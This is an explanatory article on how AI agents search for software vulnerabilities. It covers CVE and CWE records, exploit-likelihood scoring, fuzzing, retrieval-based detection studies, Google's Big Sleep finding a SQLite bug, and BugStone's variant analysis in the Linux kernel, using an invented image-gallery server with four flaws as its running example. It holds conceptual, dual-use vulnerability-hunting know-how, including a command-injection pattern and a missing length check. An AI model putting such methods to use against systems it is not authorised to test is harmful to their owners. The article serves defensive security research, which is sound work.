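# How AI agents find software vulnerabilities using known patterns, open-ended reasoning and threat intelligence

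## Software vulnerabilities, public records of them, and the agents that search for them

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use to make a program break a security rule, for instance to read another user's files or to run commands on a machine where they have no account. Security researchers have searched for such flaws for decades by reading code and running automated tools over it. In the past few years they have also used agents, which are large language models that work in a loop, using tools to read code and run programs, then acting on the results. Some agents check code against mistakes that people have already recorded and fixed, some reason about code that matches no recorded mistake, and others start from threat intelligence, which is information about what attackers are using or preparing. A single search can combine all three approaches.

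### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program runs the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities, so it needs a definition that different people can apply consistently. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers any conditions that allow a breach of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A bug with no effect on security does not count. Because a policy can be implicit, the same code may be vulnerable on one site and not on another. For example, a photo site that shows every picture to every visitor works correctly if the pictures are public but has a vulnerability if some of them are private.

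A weakness class is a type of mistake, such as a missing length check, shared by many vulnerabilities. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the public catalogue of these classes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) states in an undated explainer that most flaws found each year are variants or instances of known patterns and that new classes are uncommon. It gives no figures, but this claim is the main reason to expect that searching for known patterns will find vulnerabilities.

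An exploit is an input, or a program that produces one, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Defenders write exploits too, because a working one shows that a flaw is real, and running it again after a repair helps test the repair. If the exploit still works, the repair has failed, but an exploit that stops working doesn't prove that the repair succeeded, because the developer may have blocked one route and left the mistake in place.

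A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the maintainer does not know about it. A publicly known vulnerability is one that somebody has disclosed, normally with a fix, but it remains dangerous on every machine without the fix.

### An image-gallery server with four flaws

The rest of this section uses an invented program with four flaws as an example. It is a server where people upload photographs, sort them into albums and share private albums with friends. Most of it is written in Python, but a smaller part, written in C, decodes image files and reads the captions and keywords stored in them. Its developers publish the source code, and anyone may install the server.

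**(a) The unquoted file name.** After each upload the server makes a thumbnail by running another program, here called `shrink`, through the shell, which is the part of the operating system that interprets typed commands:

```python
def make_thumbnail(file_name):
    run_in_shell("shrink uploads/" + file_name)
```

The shell gives certain characters a special meaning, so it can treat part of an unquoted file name as part of the command. The person who uploads the file chooses that name. The usual fix is to pass the name to `shrink` without going through a shell.

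**(b) The missing length check.** Two functions in the decoder copy text from the image file into a space of fixed size:

```c
int read_caption(const char *data, size_t length) {
    char buffer[256];
    if (length > sizeof buffer) return ERROR;
    memcpy(buffer, data, length);
    /* ... */
}

int read_keywords(const char *data, size_t length) {
    char buffer[256];
    memcpy(buffer, data, length);
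    /* ... */
}
```

Someone once reported the problem in `read_caption`, and a developer added the line that rejects long text. Nobody added it to `read_keywords`, where overlong text still spills into neighbouring memory. The second function contains a variant: another occurrence of a mistake that a developer has already found and fixed in one place. (CWE also has "variant" weaknesses, but there the word marks the most specific level of the catalogue.)

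**(c) The restarting counter.** The server encrypts its messages to each viewer's phone with a session key and a counter, and the cipher is safe only if no counter value occurs twice under the same key. When a phone loses its connection and resumes the session, the server keeps the old key but restarts the counter from zero. An eavesdropper who has recorded two messages with the same key and counter value can learn something about their contents. No single line looks wrong, because the function that counts and the function that restores the key are each correct on their own.

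**(d) The bundled library.** The server includes its own copy of a library that unpacks archives, so that people can upload a whole album at once. The library's maintainers have published an advisory, a notice of which versions of a product have a vulnerability and how to fix it. The gallery's copy is one of the affected versions.

The unquoted file name belongs to a large family of flaws in which data from an untrusted person reaches a dangerous operation. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* marks four points on that path. Input enters the program at the interaction point, in this case the upload request. At the crossover point, the data stops having a property that the rest of the code relies on. In the gallery, this is where the code should have made the name safe for a shell but didn't. At the trigger point, `make_thumbnail` sends the finished command to the shell, and at the activation point, the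 shell runs it. MITRE's own example, a database query built from a web form, follows the same steps. Analysts commonly shorten this to a source, where untrusted data comes in, and a sink, where it can do damage. The two may be in different files, with a dozen functions between them. The missing length check also has a source and a sink, but the restarting counter does not, because it goes wrong even when every user is honest.

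### From a fixing commit to a list of flaws under attack

The flaw in the bundled library appears in several public records, which serve different purposes. For open-source software, the first trace is often a commit, a recorded change to the source code, in which a maintainer fixes the mistake. The commit shows which lines were wrong, but its message may not mention security.

A numbering authority, which may be the software's supplier, a research group or a national response team, then assigns the vulnerability a CVE number made of a year and a serial number. The supplier usually has the first right to assign it. Under the CVE Program's rules, the accompanying record must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw in prose, give its type or cause, and link to at least one public reference. The record may omit fixed versions, which the rules only recommend including. The authority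 should publish the record within 24 hours of disclosing the number and must do so within 72. Before publication, a number can be "reserved", with no public details.

Each CVE number identifies a vulnerability rather than a product, so forty programs that include the same vulnerable library code share one number. The gallery team will therefore find no record under the gallery's name, and any advisory it issues when it updates the library should cite that shared number. The rules also advise against numbering flaws in software that was never publicly available, such as a company's in-house code.

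The record should carry a CWE label. A CWE identifier names a type of vulnerability, while a CVE identifier names a specific vulnerability in a specific product, as the Open Source Security Foundation's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains. `read_keywords` writes past the end of a memory area, which is CWE-787, out-of-bounds write. That class ranked fifth among the most dangerous weaknesses of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. Version 5.0 of the CWE catalogue, announced in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), has 956 weaknesses at several levels of generality. "Uncontrolled resource consumption" is broad and gives a searcher little guidance. "Improper limitation of a pathname to a restricted directory" is at what MITRE calls the base level, where a description is detailed enough to suggest how to detect the mistake.

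A CVE number does not always correspond to exactly one CWE weakness type. For example, CWE treats an arithmetic overflow that leads to a memory overflow as a chain of two weaknesses, while the CVE Program counts them as one vulnerability if the memory overflow happens only because of the arithmetic overflow. Since August 2026, a CVE record may also temporarily lack a weakness type if the numbering authority cannot yet determine one.

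The advisory is the document most administrators read, and it often appears before the CVE record. The CVE Program requires a public reference to exist no later than the record, and an advisory can serve as that reference. The commit, record, label and advisory therefore don't always appear in that order, and any of them can be late, incomplete or mistaken.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives a daily estimate of the probability that someone will observe exploitation of a given CVE in the next 30 days, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS Model*. It estimates likelihood, whereas the older CVSS rates severity. Empirical Security argues that a team that repairs everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more takes on over half of all published vulnerabilities, few of which attackers will ever use. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announces the current version, which has a release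 date of 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 published CVEs. On the company's own test, in which a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0, the new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514. An EPSS score does not account for whether a particular installation of the software is reachable from the internet.

A flaw may finally be listed in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up in 2021, as SecurityWeek reported. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of active exploitation, and there is a clear remedy. Exploitation means that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission, or tried to. An attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to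 attract attackers, counts as exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing a demonstration exploit does not.

In a typical bulletin, on 18 June, CISA (2026) added a flaw in Splunk Enterprise, a log-analysis product, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue because a critical function lacked authentication and attackers had exploited it. A directive that CISA (2026) issued eight days earlier tells federal agencies to prioritise patches by KEV status, the machine's exposure, how far attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit gives them. Other organisations may follow the directive voluntarily.

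Each of these records begins when someone notices a flaw. The unquoted file name, the unchecked keywords and the restarting counter have no number or score and are not on any list, so a team that only watched the records would conclude that its gallery had one problem.

### Static analysis, fuzzing and memory-error detectors

Finding the other three means examining the code, and no tool can do that perfectly. CSET attributes this limit to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Whether an attacker can bring a program into an unsafe state is such a property. Practical tools therefore approximate, which leads to false alarms, which lower precision (the share of reported findings that are real), or misses, which lower recall (the share of the vulnerabilities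 known to be present that a search finds).

Static analysis examines code without running it. Simple tools match suspicious text. Better ones trace data from sources to sinks, which suits flaws like the unquoted file name, but they depend on a list of what counts as a source or a sink. `run_in_shell` is the gallery team's own function, so if the tool neither has it on the list nor follows the data inside it, the tool reports nothing. With the missing length check, false alarms are the more likely problem, because a tool that flags unguarded copies will also flag copies whose length a distant function has already checked. Catching the restarting counter would require a rule about this particular session design, and nobody has written one.

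Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers start from valid files, alter them at random and keep the altered files that reach new parts of the code. A fuzzer aimed at the decoder has a fair chance of producing an image with overlong keywords. A crash is good evidence that something is wrong, so fuzzing raises few false alarms. But it misses bugs in code that its inputs never reach and bugs that don't cause a crash, such as the reuse of a counter value in a gallery that continues to serve photographs.

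An overlong keyword can also overflow without visible effect if the extra bytes land somewhere harmless on that run. Memory-error detectors are designed to catch this. With AddressSanitizer, a widely used one, the compiler adds checks around the program's reads and writes to memory, and the program stops and reports the offending line as soon as one goes out of bounds. This makes the detector an oracle, a check that shows whether a flaw is real without relying on anyone's opinion. It doesn't generate inputs, and it checks only the code that runs. It can miss an overflow from one field of a record into the next, and it doesn't check shell commands or counters.

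For the bundled library none of the three is the natural tool, since comparing its version with the advisory is enough.

CSET notes that static analysis and fuzzing complement each other but take considerable expertise to set up and interpret. Agents can now do much of this work, including building the software, writing the small driver programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a library's functions, running the fuzzer and sorting the crashes. CSET also points out that an agent using a fuzzer still gets only what fuzzers can find. To find anything more, the agent has to read the code.

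### One turn of the loop

In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) review 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026. They describe an agent as a system that observes, reasons, acts and then reasons again about the result, perhaps hundreds of times, whereas a language model alone takes one prompt and returns one answer. They warn that researchers use "agent" loosely, for anything from one model with a few tools to a team of models with separate planners and critics.

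On the gallery, one turn might go like this. The agent reads the code that creates an album, sees that the visitor types the title, and hypothesises that the title may end up in a shell command. It tests this by calling a search tool to find every function that uses the title. The results show the title going only to a database call that keeps data separate from the query and to a page template that neutralises special characters, so the hypothesis fails. However, one of the files in the results also contains `make_thumbnail`, which builds a command from a file name, so the agent drops the title and begins the next turn by asking where the file name comes from.

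The agent did not need a list of sinks, because it could open `run_in_shell` and read what it does. It could also have misread the code, so its finding is only a candidate until something other than the model's judgement confirms it. A candidate is a code location or claim flagged as possibly vulnerable.

Long searches also need memory because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Nie and colleagues distinguish working memory in the current prompt from notes kept outside it and from lasting stores of earlier findings. Without some record of what it has tried, an agent may well test the album title again an hour later.

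The harness is the software around the model that divides the work, supplies tools and collects results. For the gallery, it might assign one agent to uploads, another to the image decoder and a third to sessions, each with a search tool, a compiler and its own copy of the server to run. It then merges duplicate candidates and stops the search when the budget runs out. How it divides the work affects what the agents can find. If one agent receives the function that counts messages and another the function that resumes sessions, neither sees all the code involved in the restarting counter.

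The harness is also the natural place to limit what an agent may access and to log what it did. In the literature that Nie and colleagues reviewed, researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or behaviour that an outsider can audit. Anyone who runs such an agent against their own server has to add the limits and the log themselves.

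## Checking code against catalogues of known weaknesses

The gallery's unquoted file name closely matches an entry in the CWE catalogue, CWE-78 (OS command injection), which covers programs that build an operating-system command from outside input without neutralising the characters a shell treats specially. A person auditing the gallery could keep that entry open and look for matches. For an agent, whoever builds the harness has to decide how the model will use the catalogue. The model may rely on its training, or the harness may put a checklist in the prompt, run one agent per weakness class, look up entries for each piece of code, or supply tools for querying the program's structure.

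### What a model knows without help

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested how well current models use what they learned in training. They showed each model a vulnerable function and, separately, the same function after the commit that fixed it. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one. On 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, Grok 4.3 scored 25%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18% and GPT-5.2 scored 11%. Most of the errors were false alarms. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, and the other two models each did so in 53%.

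Random guessing would judge both versions correctly in 25% of pairs and get both wrong in another 25%, calling the vulnerable version safe and the fixed one vulnerable. Opus 4.8 got both wrong in 2% of pairs and Grok 4.3 in 4%, so their verdicts carry some information about the flaw. The more common F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hides failures to tell the two versions apart. GPT-5.2 scored 0.67, the same as a program that flags every function in a balanced set.

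In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), general-purpose models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 15% to 46% of safe samples as vulnerable. The paper argues for a specialised model, which is a reason to be careful with its rankings, but the over-flagging is consistent with Cichoń and Dmitruk's findings.

### Checklists and specialist agents

A checklist is the easiest addition. The one in *VulnLLM-R* (2025) has a line for each weakness class. For division by zero, for example, the model has to verify that the code checks inputs before dividing by them.

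In *Routing Ceilings Are Domain-Independent*, Cázares (2026) tested longer checklists, which included typical forms of each flaw and similar-looking safe patterns, on three open-weight models. On code that another model wrote for the test, the checklists brought most scores close to 100%. On real Python code from commits that fixed CVEs, every model did worse with the checklist than without it, on both SQL injection and path traversal (where a file name leads outside its intended folder). GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score on SQL injection fell from 61.5% to 48.9%, then to 41.7% after Cázares revised the checklist using the model's mistakes. Each real-code test had only 30 samples, so some of these drops amount to a few verdicts, but scores fell in every case. A checklist tuned on textbook examples therefore needs testing on real code before use.

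Another option is to give each class of weakness its own agent. In *VulAgent* (2025), a coordinating agent reads the code and assigns only the specialists that seem relevant, so the encryption specialist doesn't check code that has no encryption. This keeps each prompt short, but if the coordinator misjudges the code, the right specialist never checks it. *VulAgent* therefore keeps three specialists as a fallback for when the coordinator doesn't call the others.

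### Looking up entries for each function

Retrieval means searching a collection of texts for the ones relevant to the code being checked and adding only those to the prompt, rather than the whole catalogue. The model can also use new catalogue entries without being retrained.

*Vul-RAG* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an influential early version, took its knowledge from past fixes rather than from the catalogue. A model studied Linux kernel vulnerabilities and recorded what each piece of code did, why it was vulnerable and how the patch repaired it, replacing specific function and variable names with general descriptions. To check a new function, the model first described what it does, and the system searched for recorded flaws in code with a similar purpose. The model then took the results one at a time and flagged the function if it had the recorded cause and lacked the recorded fix.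 With GPT-4, Vul-RAG reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.21, against 0.10 for the best earlier tool in the comparison. In a user study, participants who read the generated knowledge judged code correctly 77% of the time, compared with 60% for those without it.

*VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) returned to the CWE catalogue and turned each entry into a short passage with its name, its description and an example of vulnerable code. These passages are hard to search. `make_thumbnail` consists of identifiers and punctuation, whereas the entry for command injection is English prose about commands and special characters. The two have few words in common, so a search with the raw code may match entries by coincidence, for example through a shared variable name.

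VulTriage therefore asks the model to guess first. The model reads the function and writes at most two short descriptions of weaknesses it might contain, and the system searches with those. For `make_thumbnail`, the guesses might be "operating-system command built from an untrusted file name" and "path traversal through an upload name". The search then scores each catalogue passage in two ways:

similarity = α × (closeness in meaning) + (1 − α) × (weight of shared terms)

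Both parts come from an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers. The first part measures closeness in meaning as the cosine of the angle between the query's list and the passage's, so "command built from a file name" can match an entry that uses other words. The second part adds up the importance of each term that occurs in both texts, so an exact phrase such as "buffer overflow" still counts. The setting α, between 0 and 1, balances the two. In their tests, Tang and colleagues retrieved at most two entries per function.

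If the model predicts that the code is safe, it writes a generic query and gets back a general pattern to inspect. This kind of retrieval can help pin down a flaw the model has already flagged as possible, but it is much less likely to reveal one the model has overlooked, because the results aren't specific to that flaw.

VulTriage adds two more things to the prompt. The first is a plain-language description of the function's structure, including which branches it takes and how its parameters move through the code. If a length check guards a copy, the description shows that the length is compared before it reaches the copy. The second is a summary of what the function does, which the model writes under instructions not to judge whether the code is vulnerable. A final call then makes that judgment with a yes or no.

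Tang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 435 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul, a collection of mostly C and C++ functions from real security fixes. It got 147 pairs right (34%), compared with 81 (19%) for the best competing system. It flagged 81% of the vulnerable functions but also 54% of the fixed ones. For rough comparison, Cichoń and Dmitruk found that Opus 4.8 got 9% of pairs right and Grok 4.3 got 18% on 200 PrimeVul pairs without added context, although the samples and prompts differed.

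To see what each part contributed, the team removed them one at a time on 131 of the pairs.

| Version | Pairs right | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55 | 110 | 58 |
| Without structural account | 42 | 100 | 66 |
| Without catalogue entries | 45 | 108 | 73 |
| Without functional summary | 42 | 102 | 78 |

In this test, the catalogue entries helped the system find only two more vulnerable functions but prevented 15 false alarms. The subset seems to have been easier than the whole set, since the full system got 42% of the subset's pairs right and only 34% overall. In a second test, on 118 Kotlin functions, VulTriage had an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.44 for the next best system, but only 20 of those functions were vulnerable.

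### Independent tests of retrieval

In *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026) reran the 2024 system on 586 pairs with open-weight models. The best reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.29, and a model with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 30 billion. Results were best on access-control flaws and worst on improper input validation, where the relevant checks are often spread across several places. The team also questioned the quality of the recorded knowledge, which GPT-3.5 had written, because it may limit any model that uses it.

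A larger study followed in September. Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, began with 31 published studies of retrieval for vulnerability detection and found only six with enough code and documentation to run. They compared these six systems, which include Vul-RAG and VulTriage, on the same PrimeVul pairs using a pool of 22 open-weight models. The published gains did not appear in this comparison, and the results depended heavily on the choice of model.

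Even when the model received the correct knowledge directly, without a search, its pairwise accuracy reached only 0.51. That is about twice the 0.25 expected from random guessing, so the right entry does help. But in nearly half the pairs, the model still misjudged at least one of the two versions, and better search alone won't fix those errors. Part of the reason may be that a vulnerable function and its repaired version look so alike that the search returns the same entry for both. The model can then tell them apart only if it uses the entry to examine the one line that differs.

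### RAVEN and its model judges

*RAVEN* (Jamwal, Shao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses retrieval to write reports about vulnerable code. Its collection holds 1,321 CWE entries and 70 reports by Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, on zero-days that attackers had used. One agent searches the collection and identifies the flaw, a second assesses its impact, and a third writes the report and proposes a fix. Unlike VulTriage, RAVEN uses the raw code as its search query. Jamwal and colleagues acknowledge that this can return unrelated entries that merely share variable names or function calls with the code, and they add a step that reorders the results by relevance.

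Researchers ran four Falcon models on 105 memory-safety samples from a US government test collection. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report from 0 to 10 on its structure, agreement with the known answer, reasoning and fix. Average scores ranged from 5.72 to 7.68, and none of the ten search configurations was consistently best. The paper's abstract gives 54.21% as the average quality score, but the results section gives it as the share of proposed fixes that both judges accepted as valid code addressing the cause.

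The judges preferred the larger Falcon model's reports, but their scores don't show whether the catalogue helped, because Jamwal and colleagues did not run the system without retrieval. Every sample was vulnerable, so the test also couldn't measure how often RAVEN would raise a false alarm. The judges had the correct answers to compare against but only read the fixes, which is weaker evidence than compiling and running them. They also noticed that fixes from one of the smaller models often just disabled the faulty behaviour.

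### Tools that answer questions about program structure

To determine whether an uploader chooses the value in `file_name`, an agent needs facts about the program that a catalogue entry doesn't contain. It can get these facts from a code property graph, which combines the grammar of each statement, the order in which statements can run, and which values depend on which others. An analyst can query the graph for every path from a source to a sink.

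Such queries need a specialised language that models often get wrong. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) therefore presents codebadger, a server that offers common queries as tools an agent can call. It uses an existing analysis engine called Joern. One tool returns the paths from untrusted input to dangerous operations. Another returns a slice, meaning only the code that affects a chosen line, and a third looks for bounds checks.

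In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used these tools to review GGML, a numerical library with 8,667 functions. It located 54 places that allocate memory and more than 300 potentially dangerous operations, then opened the code only where something looked suspicious. It reported several problems, including allocation sizes that can overflow when several numbers are multiplied. In another trial, it found a previously unreported buffer overflow in the image library libtiff, which AddressSanitizer confirmed. These case studies show that the tools make a large codebase manageable, but they don't show how much better an agent does with them than with ordinary text search.

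Like other static analysis tools, these depend on their lists of sources and sinks, so an empty result may mean only that a tool didn't recognise one end of a path. Codebadger also caps the number of paths it returns to keep the work manageable.

### When added knowledge helps and when it misleads

Added knowledge helps a model most when it is new to the model, such as a weakness class catalogued after its training or a rule specific to one project. Command injection is a very old class, and a strong model's training data almost certainly included many descriptions of it. Retrieving CWE-78 for `make_thumbnail` therefore mostly repeats what the model knows, though the text may still help it check the right conditions before giving a verdict.

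*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a strong model. It tested the general-purpose agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, on a controlled set of C and C++ flaws. Codex found 68% of the known memory leaks, with a precision of 42%, and 40% of the use-after-free flaws, where a program keeps using memory it has released, with a precision of 45%. KNighter, a specialised tool built on language models, found nothing in either class. Tools and models missed some flaws because they did not know the role of a relevant function, such as allocating or releasing memory, and others because they never examined some of the places where the program calls such a function. A general description of the weakness class would not include the functions' roles or the places where they are called.

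Misleading knowledge usually begins with a wrong guess about the weakness class. Without a checklist, one of the models that Cázares tested labelled 10 of the 15 path-traversal flaws it detected as command injection or code execution, apparently because a function that runs commands appeared nearby. In *DREA* (2026), which tests agents that explore whole repositories, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 often defaulted to "insufficient input validation" whatever the real flaw was. If a system like VulTriage searched with that phrase, it would retrieve an entry so broad that it fits almost any function. The models in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) also changed their verdicts when the text around the code changed, by amounts that varied with the class. Some of the disputed records in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) show that knowledge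 taken from CVE records can also carry a wrong CWE label.

One protection is to look up the official entry after the model suspects a weakness and before it assigns a label. The agent in *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) can't report a weakness until it has fetched and examined MITRE's definition, and the system keeps a finding only if it appears in at least three of five runs. Repeated runs remove random errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

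### The unquoted file name, checked against its entry

Flaws like the unquoted file name are among the easier ones for this approach. DREA's results were best on flaws where data visibly travels from a source to a sink, and worst on flaws where a protection is missing. To decide whether `make_thumbnail` matches CWE-78, an agent has to check whether a shell interprets the command, whether an outsider controls part of it, and whether anything makes that part harmless before it reaches the shell.

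The agent can't answer any of these questions from the function's text alone, so it opens `run_in_shell` and sees that it hands the whole string to a shell. It then looks for every place that calls `make_thumbnail`. Suppose there are two. When someone uploads an album as an archive, the server replaces every character in each file name except letters, digits and dots. When someone uploads a single photo, the server passes on the name from the request unchanged. The first caller is safe, but the function is still vulnerable because the second lets any uploader put commands into the string the shell runs.

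The agent can support its reading of the code with a harmless test on its own copy of the server. It uploads a photo with a space in its name and logs what `shrink` receives. If the name arrives in two pieces, the shell has interpreted it as command text. The agent can then report the catalogue entry number, the path from request to shell with a file and line for each step, the lack of any safeguard on that path, and the test result.

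The class label affects the repair. If the agent had called this path traversal, it might have suggested rejecting names that lead to another folder, and a developer could follow that advice without fixing the shell problem. CWE-78 points to the right fix, which is to avoid passing the name to the shell.

The gallery also has a function that makes album covers:

```python
def make_cover(album_id):
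    run_in_shell("shrink covers/" + str(album_id) + ".jpg")
```

It joins a value to a command and sends the result to the same shell, so a search would return CWE-78 again, and a model that saw only this function would probably flag it. The agent traces `album_id` back and finds that the database assigns it as a whole number when someone creates an album. Users can choose which album to open, but the server looks up their choice and passes on the number from the database. Digits have no special meaning in that command, so the agent should dismiss the candidate and record why, because the dismissal depends on code elsewhere. If the developers later let users pick a word as their album's identifier, this line will have the same flaw as `make_thumbnail`.

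## Using past fixes to find the same mistake elsewhere

A catalogue entry describes a mistake that any program might contain, while a fixing commit records a mistake found in one program, the functions involved and the change that corrected it. Variant analysis means searching other code for the mistake behind a known fix. Attackers do this too. Google Project Zero said a main reason for building an agent called Big Sleep was that attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that maintainers had already patched, and fuzzing wasn't catching those variants first.

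The case for giving this job to a language model is that a past fix removes ambiguity. An agent told only to find a vulnerability somewhere in a program has to decide where to look and what kind of mistake to look for. A past fix lets it start from the specific theory that a similar mistake probably exists nearby.

That theory is often right because of how people maintain large projects. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that each Linux kernel maintainer looks after one part of the kernel, and that people who report a bug usually fix only the case they ran into. For example, a kernel macro that sets up a queue of background jobs can fail and return an empty pointer, so every caller has to check the result. The kernel uses this macro in at least 197 places, and the researchers found 16 separate fixes for callers that had skipped the check, with listed examples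 dating from 2016 to 2023. Each fix also showed attackers what to look for in the remaining callers.

### From one commit to a list of places

BugStone, a system presented in the 2025 paper, is a clear example of the usual steps. It begins by reading the change, stripping out email headers and links. A commit normally shows only a few lines around each edit, and the cause may be further away, so BugStone also adds the whole function.

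A model then states the unsafe condition as a short rule. For the queue macro, the rule is that callers must check the result before using it, because the macro may return an empty pointer. Wu and colleagues want a rule to name the function whose misuse causes the bug, the action that prevents it, the likely harm and any limits on where the rule applies. A rule that is too abstract makes the search flag far too much code, while one that is too detailed fits only the original bug.

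A simple static tool then lists every place that uses the macro, and a model is given the rule and judges whether the code at each place breaks it. BugStone flagged 10 of the 197 places. Reviewers agreed that four of the 10 broke the rule and that three of those four were bugs like the original.

Models judged code more accurately when given a written rule than when given an old patch for the same kind of mistake. Wu and colleagues tested this on 770 kernel fixes, showing each model the code before and after the fix. Llama 4 judged both versions correctly in 17% of pairs with no guidance, 64% with an example patch and 79% with a rule. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 37%, 78% and 83% under the same conditions. The patch also made the prompt more than twice as long. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results with patches to their uneven quality and the amount of unrelated material they contain.

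These scores are much higher than the 51% that Kaniewski and colleagues measured when they gave models the correct knowledge about a flaw. The two studies used different data, and BugStone's task was also easier. Its rules mostly name a specific function and check, and a reader can often tell whether code breaks a rule by looking at one function. The team also left out 1,021 of the 1,910 patches it collected, including fixes for concurrency problems and for mistakes spread across several functions, so the 79% applies to mistakes that suit the method.

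An agent that reads a patch should also check whether it works. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in telnetd, a remote-login service, which passed text from remote users to the login program without cleaning it. Attackers could gain full control of a machine without a password. A second CVE record appeared four weeks after the first because the patch did not clean the text thoroughly enough. An agent that used the patched code as an example of safe code would have missed the second flaw and any other code with the same weak check.

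### Big Sleep and SQLite, October 2024

Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, gave an early demonstration of the method in October 2024, when it found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day it was reported, before it reached an official release. The Big Sleep team believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software.

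The team collected recent SQLite commits and removed the trivial ones by hand. It gave the agent each commit's message and changed lines, and asked it to review the current code for related problems the developers might have left unfixed. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

The seed, the commit that started the successful search, changed how SQLite handles query conditions on virtual tables, whose contents come from code rather than storage. The agent formed a vague hypothesis that SQLite still mishandled some of these conditions. It adapted the commit's test, but that test needed an extension missing from its copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the source for an available virtual table, found one that generates series of numbers, and wrote a query for it. The query reached code that the agent had not originally targeted and failed an assertion, a check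 that developers include in test builds, which stopped the program.

The agent did not explain the mistake precisely until after the crash. SQLite identifies a column by its number but uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. One function treated −1 like any other column number, so it wrote to memory just before the start of an array. The seed commit was only loosely related to this bug. The team says this is common when people do variant analysis by hand, because understanding one bug often leads a researcher to another.

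SQLite's developers and Google had both fuzzed SQLite heavily, so the team looked into why nobody had found the bug. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, built SQLite without the extension that contained the faulty function. Another setup included an older copy of the function that didn't have the bug. A third setup could have reached the bug, but apparently few people ran it. The team checked that the starting inputs for this third setup contained the relevant keywords, then ran it for 150 CPU-hours and still didn't find the bug. Fuzzers usually favor inputs that reach new code, which turned out to be a poor way to find this bug.

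The team acknowledged that the comparison is not entirely fair to fuzzing. The fuzzer it used, AFL, works poorly on query languages because the program rejects most randomly altered text as invalid. The team called its results highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably find at least as much. It also described one successful run without saying how many commits led nowhere, so the method can work, but its success rate is unknown.

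### 135 rules in the Linux kernel

BugStone's trial on the Linux kernel gives a better idea of the hit rate. Wu and colleagues took 119 rules from patches linked to 23 published studies, then added 16 by having a small model summarise 1.06 million kernel patches and grouping similar summaries. Most of the 135 rules are simple. Fifty-four require the caller to check the result of a function that can fail, and another 57 require code to release something a function acquired if a later step fails.

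The static tool found 148,664 pieces of code to check against these rules. Llama 4 flagged 22,568 of them as possible violations. Reviewers checked a random sample of 400 and confirmed 246, or about 62%.

In the laboratory test, 92% of the same model's reports were correct. The drop is unsurprising because half of the code in that test broke a rule, whereas most kernel code follows the rules. Even at the same error rate, false alarms make up a larger share of the model's reports when real violations are rare. Some errors came from misreading the order in which code runs. For example, the model sometimes reported that an error path failed to release memory when the program had not yet allocated any.

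Not every confirmed violation is a vulnerability, either. Of the 246 violations, 22 could cause the code to use an invalid pointer, 80 leak memory or other resources, and 85 are type errors, such as storing a number in a variable too small for it. The rest include performance problems. Sometimes breaking the rule is harmless, because the calling function cleans up or because a failure so early in start-up would only end the module. Maintainers also told the team that they had deliberately left out some checks.

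Wu and colleagues could not review 22,568 findings individually, and sending them all to the kernel's maintainers, who already had other bugs to fix, would have overwhelmed them. The team instead ranked the findings by rule and likely impact, and began work on a tool to recheck them and search the mailing lists for earlier reports.

### Rules from 2,710 fixes

BugStone took its rules from one project and applied them to that same project. In September 2026, IBM researchers, including several who had worked on BugStone, described a successor called BUGSTONE-E2E in *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026). It mines rules from the fixes for thousands of open-source vulnerabilities, uses them to search for bugs, tests what it finds and drafts repairs.

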